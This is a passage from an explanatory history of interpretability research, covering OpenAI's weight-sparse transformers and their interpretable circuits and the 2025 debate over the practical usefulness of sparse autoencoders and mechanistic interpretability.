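OpenAI returned to the idea of changing the model itself, which Anthropic had tried by changing the activation function to softmax linear units. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the model's connections by setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. Each neuron then has only a few input and output connections, which makes it harder to spread a concept across many neurons.

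The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they replaced the rest of the model with its average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. This explanation covers both the neurons and the attention, which neither Redwood's circuit nor Anthropic's graphs did.

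Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a longer list would dilute the average and predicted that the model would close it wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation therefore helped people fool the model, which a member of the causal scrubbing team had proposed as a practical test.

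The work again relied on hand-picked tasks and slow manual analysis. The researchers wrote all 20 tasks by hand and fully interpreted circuits for only three, which they chose because they looked simple. Each circuit took a researcher about a day. Sparse models are also very inefficient to train and run, and the team had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The researchers have begun to connect sparse models to existing ordinary ones, but the results are preliminary. In a LessWrong post announcing the work, they say their main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

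### The argument over usefulness in 2025

By then some of the field's leading supporters had lost confidence in dictionaries for other reasons. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Nanda, reported that sparse autoencoders had disappointed on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including kinds the detector had not seen in training. Simple linear probes on the model's activations did better than probes on autoencoder features. The team decided to give basic research on autoencoders a lower priority but keep them as one tool among several.

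This result is weak evidence about circuits, because a detector does not need to show how a model reaches its answer. It is more relevant to whether autoencoders reliably find the variables that matter, since a probe on a few features should then have worked well on new kinds of request. Makelov and colleagues had seen a similar gap between features that people could interpret and directions that worked for the task.

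Two months later, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of work had produced little of practical value, and that a system as complex as a large language model probably has no description short enough for a person to understand. They preferred to study high-level representations, an approach Hendrycks had helped develop. The thousands of features for two-digit addition lend their view some support, although the Anthropic team could still predict several effects of changing them.

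Christopher Potts, who studies language and AI at Stanford, defended interpretability research against such critics in August 2025. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had already given one answer to the charge that the work lacked results. They compared their method to a microscope, which people value for the discoveries it makes possible, and offered their case studies as proof that particular mechanisms exist. That is a fair defence of the Dallas and poetry results, but a weaker answer to someone who wants to know whether a model is safe, since the method gave no satisfying account of about three-quarters of the prompts. The classifier that stopped relying on gender is better evidence of usefulness, because the researchers measured the improvement.

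In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team announced a wider change of direction, which it called pragmatic interpretability. It would stop aiming to reverse-engineer whole models and instead choose problems that matter for AI safety, measure its progress on them, and try the simplest method first.
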